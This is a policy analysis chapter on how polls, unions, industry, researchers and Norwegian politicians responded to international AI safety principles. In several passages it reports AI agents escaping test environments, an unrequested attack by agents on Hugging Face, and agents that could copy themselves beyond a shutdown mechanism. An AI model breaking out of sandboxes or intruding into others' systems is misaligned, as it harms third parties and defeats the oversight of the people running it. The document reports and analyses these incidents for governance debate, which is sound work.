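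Publicity works when outsiders can see that a developer has left something out. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanied a new model. After critics complained, it published a short report about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the promises it made in Seoul.

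CNA reported that OpenAI and other companies took weeks or months to disclose several cases of agents breaking out of their test environments, and disclosed some only after independent researchers had found them. This is the best argument for requiring developers by law to report incidents, since critics can't embarrass a company into revealing an incident they don't know about.

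## How have the public and civil society responded?

Most people in recent international polls have mixed feelings about AI, and large majorities in Europe want governments to regulate it. No published poll seems to cover Langsikt's Ten AI Commandments or the Finnish-Norwegian Call, so the available responses to those texts come from campaigners, unions, companies, researchers and politicians.

### What the polls measure

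Pollsters ask how people feel about AI, whom they trust to regulate it, and what rules they want. Someone can worry about AI but trust their government to deal with it, or be enthusiastic about AI but still want strict rules.

One of the broadest comparisons comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries and two separate American samples, all from the first half of 2025. Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally.

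The wording of a poll question makes a large difference to the result. Pew asked people to weigh excitement about AI against concern, and 16 percent of Indians said they were more excited than concerned. The same year, the polling company Ipsos found that 65 percent of Indians were excited about AI and 66 percent were nervous, according to Apeejay News, so at least 31 percent must have reported both feelings. Another 39 percent of Indians told Pew they were equally concerned and excited. Including them brings Pew's total to 55 percent, which is much closer to the Ipsos figure. The two polls also used different samples, and about a quarter of Indians gave Pew no answer.

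None of this measures opinion about a set of principles. Few people have read one, and a median of 14 percent across the countries Pew surveyed had heard nothing about AI. If a pollster asked Norwegians about the Call, many would probably base their answers on the pollster's one-sentence description or on their opinion of Prime Minister Støre.

### Concern and trust

The figures below are percentages from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025). The last column gives the share of respondents who have a lot of trust or some trust in their own country to regulate AI effectively.

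| Country | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited | Trust own country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 44 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 37 |
| United Kingdom | 39 | 46 | 13 | 57 |
| Netherlands | 34 | 48 | 16 | 68 |
| Sweden | 31 | 45 | 22 | 55 |
| Germany | 29 | 53 | 17 | 70 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 89 |
| Median of 25 countries | 34 | 42 | 16 | 55 |

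Sweden was the only Nordic country in the survey. Swedes were slightly less worried about AI than people in the median country, and only Israel had a larger share of people who were mainly excited. But Swedes' trust in their own country to regulate AI was at the median, level with Spain and South Korea and well below Germany. Swedes are unusually likely to say that most people can be trusted, so trusting strangers doesn't seem to lead automatically to trusting the state to regulate a new technology. Norwegians and Finns might answer differently.

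In a Pew survey, 54 percent of Swedes trusted the EU to regulate AI, about the same share as trusted Sweden to do so. Only 25 percent trusted the United States and 15 percent China. This gives Nordic politicians some reason to expect support at home for international rules, though Pew didn't ask about such rules.

High trust in a country's ability to regulate AI tends to go with less worry about AI. In 19 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI had more trust in their own country to regulate it, according to Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*. The pattern is less consistent between countries. In Pew's figures, the correlation between the share who trust their own country and the share who are mainly concerned is about −0.5, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. Australia is an exception, with 65 percent trusting their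 country and 49 percent mainly concerned. In Japan, both figures are low.

Trust in regulators doesn't necessarily reduce worry about AI, because people who like AI may be more willing to trust regulators in the first place. Trust also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after President Trump returned to office, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners.

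The 89 percent of Indians who trusted their country to regulate AI were probably expressing confidence in the country more than a judgement about AI policy. In the same survey, 54 percent of Indians said they had heard nothing about AI or gave no answer, so at least 43 percent trusted their country to regulate AI without reporting that they had heard of it. Ipsos found a lower figure, 65 percent, when it asked about trust in the government to regulate AI "responsibly".

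A 2024 Ipsos poll included China, which Pew did not survey. It found that 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. The poll was online, which over-represents educated people in cities, and some Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they said. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several large surveys, finds the most optimism and the most trust in government regulation in Southeast Asia, and more scepticism in Europe and North America.

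### Support for rules, testing and a slower pace

The EU's Eurobarometer survey presented people with two statements about AI in February and March 2026. Across the EU, 80 percent agreed that governments should regulate AI development carefully for safety "even if this means that AI developers face some constraints", according to The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools*. Only 15 percent wanted as few restrictions as possible, even at some risk to safety.

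YouGov found less support in 2025, when 55 to 73 percent of respondents in each of seven EU countries said effective regulation was more important than encouraging AI development. The gap is more likely due to the wording, because "encouraging development" sounds better than accepting "some safety risks". The choice of countries can't explain much of it, since those seven have about three quarters of the EU's population.

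Many Europeans haven't made up their minds about AI. According to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, between 41 and 45 percent of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or didn't know when asked about its merits. The article concludes that people want rules rather than bans.

Americans also seem willing to accept slower AI development. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI. But the question about rules combined safety with data security, so someone who fears a leak of her bank details could give the same answer as someone who fears an AI-designed virus.

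These polls offer less evidence of support for an international institution. The closest question is Pew's about the EU, an international body that already regulates AI. In the median country, 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. These answers don't show whether people want a new UN agency.

These surveys also can't show whether people in high-trust countries want more rules, because Pew asked about trust but not regulation. People who trust their government may want it to do more, or they may see less need for rules because they assume officials will step in when necessary. All of these polls took place before the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, so opinion may have changed since.

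### AlgorithmWatch and existing law

Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch argued against talk of runaway AI a week before Støre and Stubb launched the Call. *Künstliche Intelligenz ist kein Naturereignis* ("Artificial intelligence is not a natural event"; Spielkamp, 2026) relies partly on Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden. Dignum argues that an AI agent can't hack, acquire resources or improve itself without computing power, energy, money and access rights, all of which people grant. If an agent has wide powers and no supervision, she says, the company's management has failed.

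Spielkamp therefore thinks Sam Altman and others at OpenAI should have to fear prison for the attack on Hugging Face. The United States has some of the world's toughest laws against hacking, and prosecutors have used them to threaten activists with long prison sentences. Spielkamp compares AI to nuclear weapons, which have come close to causing disaster several times because warning systems failed. After those failures, nobody blamed the weapons, and governments built better controls.

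Dignum is right that calling the attack a loss of control over technology can make it sound as if nobody was responsible. OpenAI's staff gave the agents computing power and a test environment, but the agents got access to Hugging Face by breaking in. People made the attack possible, but Dignum's argument doesn't show that they could have predicted it or stopped it in time.

Existing law may also be less useful than Spielkamp suggests. The main American anti-hacking statute applies to people who intentionally break into a computer, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to do so. A prosecutor would have to argue that running the test amounted to intent, which is difficult. A civil negligence claim looks more promising because the company missed warning signs. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act until August 2026,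 after the attack.

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but finds that extreme predictions, hopeful or fearful, weaken the analysis behind AI governance. Spielkamp also welcomed the intention behind the Call, according to cash.ch. Governments could enforce existing laws, as he advises, and still follow the Call, since prosecutors would do the first and diplomats the second. His objection is strongest against a government that uses the long negotiations as an excuse not to enforce those laws.

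### Unions and engineers

Nordic unions and engineers have focused on jobs and on who gets the gains from AI. Eirik Mofoss of Langsikt told ANE, the association of Nordic engineers, that AI was already changing professions that had seemed fairly safe, such as software engineering and law, and was moving from individual tasks to entire workflows.

What a union can bargain over depends on how much of a job AI does. If AI writes an engineer's test reports, her union can negotiate over what she does with the time saved. If AI does the whole design, there may be no job left to redesign, and the union has to bargain over retraining, redundancy pay or a share of the profits. Nordic countries have some experience with such bargaining. In Sweden, a reform that grew out of an agreement between unions and employers has since 2022 let many workers study for up to a year on as much as 80 percent of their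 pay, subject to a ceiling.

Mofoss says society shouldn't shame people who end up outside the labour market, and he counts tripartite cooperation as a Nordic advantage. But a union bargains with the employer, who is usually only a customer of the AI developer. If a hospital saves 10 million kroner by using AI and pays the developer 8 million, staff and management have 2 million left to share. Bargaining in Norway can't recover the 8 million, so the unions also need the changes to tax and ownership that Langsikt calls for in its first commandment.

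### Industry

Companies' positions vary. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to delay parts of the AI Act for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules made it harder for Europe to compete. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay for high-risk systems that November. The companies' objection is fair for rules on ordinary business software, where mistakes are usually small and correctable. It's less persuasive for rules on frontier models, which few European companies build.

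The European AI Forum, a network of AI associations, sees dependence on foreign AI as the main danger. Its *No surprise, no wake-up call — this is the reckoning* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government ordered a block on foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Forum demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. Langsikt had worried about the same weakness, and the order showed that it was real. But a European frontier developer would need testing as much as an American one, and having more developers could make it harder to agree on a slowdown.

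Some of the largest developers have asked for stronger international oversight than the governments behind the Call did. In June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Anthropic had issued a similar statement the week before.

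Critics ask why companies would want rules that restrict them. The Weizenbaum-Institut's *Was steckt hinter dem Ruf nach einer Verlangsamung der KI-Entwicklung?* puts the question to Sebastian Koth, who studies how digital markets are made. Companies may want such rules because expensive rules keep out smaller competitors, or because warnings about a product's power also advertise it. Spielkamp quotes the technology critic Brian Merchant, who sees the companies' warnings as hype, a sign of real danger and a reason to fear their growing power, all at once. This is probably the right attitude, since a company can profit from a warning that is also true. Its motives are a reason to have outsiders check the warning rather than to dismiss it.

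### Researchers and campaigners

Some researchers think the danger is overstated, or at least badly described. In early 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story comparing AI to the invention of the atomic bomb, illustrated with a robot whose face was half human and half metal skull. *Von wegen „Todesmaschine”*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, objects that the story lumps together things as different as chatbots misused by criminals, drones over Ukraine, autonomous fighter jets and Chinese robots. It also argues that the picture encourages readers to fear AI as if it were a person, when the real question is how people use it.

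The criticism of the robot skull on the cover is convincing, because a drone and a chatbot need different rules. Months later, however, OpenAI's agents organised an attack that nobody had asked for. The criticism still holds, but the incident makes it harder to treat AI safety purely as a question of how people choose to use AI.

Others think the response is too weak. In late September 2026, after leading companies had slowed some of their work, Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, head of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, called on them to open their systems, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Experten fordern Kurswechsel von KI-Konzernen*. This would help independent researchers, who can't study what the companies keep closed. But if opening a system means publishing the model's weights, criminals get them too. Giving access only to approved researchers would bring much of the benefit with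 less danger.

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Campaign Statement* calls for an international regime to enforce the ban on the principle of "trust but verify". The group has also had lawyers draft a full bill for the British Parliament and has given it to the prime minister's office. The bill gives members of Parliament exact wording to debate, which neither the red lines campaign nor the Call does. The usual objection is that Britain can't stop a project in the United States or China. A British law could still give other countries a text to copy, but the United States and China would still need to agree.

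### The Norwegian debate

In spring 2026 a contributor to Digi.no, a Norwegian technology site, argued that Norwegians talk about AI constantly but almost only as a tool. The contributor had built a program to collect and classify 1,341 Norwegian articles published between 2023 and 15 March 2026. More than 80 percent were about business and productivity, the labour market, culture or education. About 8 percent were about geopolitics and power, but most of those dealt with China, disinformation, Big Data or military AI. Fewer than ten of the 1,341 treated AI itself as a source of power.

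According to the writer, AI companies sell their services below cost until people depend on them, and can then raise the price, as Uber did with taxi rides. The companies also write hidden instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, which gives them influence over what people read. The writer found no article that linked dependence to subsidised prices or explicitly discussed the hidden instructions.

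The code is public, so other people can check the work, but the count has several limits:

- The writer chose the categories. If every article on geopolitics and power counted, the total would be about 107, not fewer than ten.
- The program sorted the articles, and small errors matter when the result is so small. If it put just 2 percent of them in the wrong category, that would be 27 articles, about three times as many as it found.
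- The total depends on which publications the program searched and how it recognised an article about AI. Newspapers behind paywalls are easy to miss.
- The count gives a short notice as much weight as a long feature that half the country discusses. The dictionary-makers' word of the year for 2025 was *tekoligark* ("tech oligarch"), which suggests that the subject had reached a wide audience.
- It ended before the Hugging Face attack and the Call.

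A better count would probably still show that most Norwegian coverage treated AI as something to use, but it might not produce the same figure of 0.7 percent. That figure is also a poor measure of how much coverage dealt with severe risk, because an article on biological weapons wouldn't necessarily count as one about the companies' power.

By September, politicians at least were discussing how to control AI. *Norge bør ta initiativ til å stoppe ondsinnet KI* (2026), an article in Digi.no by Conservative Storting member Bård Ludvig Thorheim, urged the Labour government to start an international effort on AI safety. It appeared on the day of the launch, a few hours before NRK reported the Call. The two sides therefore agreed on the main point before either could have responded to the other. Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported that Digitalisation minister Torgeir Micaelsen said that evening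 that AI was a "fantastic technology" but needed stronger regulation.

Thorheim went further than the Call and proposed binding cooperation modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states and technology companies could inspect each other's work. He also wanted tougher conditions for supplying Norwegian electricity to data centres, and called the government naive for treating them as the smelting plants of our time.

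He also wanted states and companies to develop an "anti-AI weapon" that could quickly shut down malicious or uncontrolled AI. He reasoned that no company would build one alone because there is no commercial market for it. A developer could usefully build a shutdown mechanism into its own data centres, but that mechanism could not stop an agent that had copied itself elsewhere. A weapon able to find and stop such an agent would have to break into other people's computers. A state could also use the weapon against its rivals, so it would need at least as much outside control as the models it was meant to stop.
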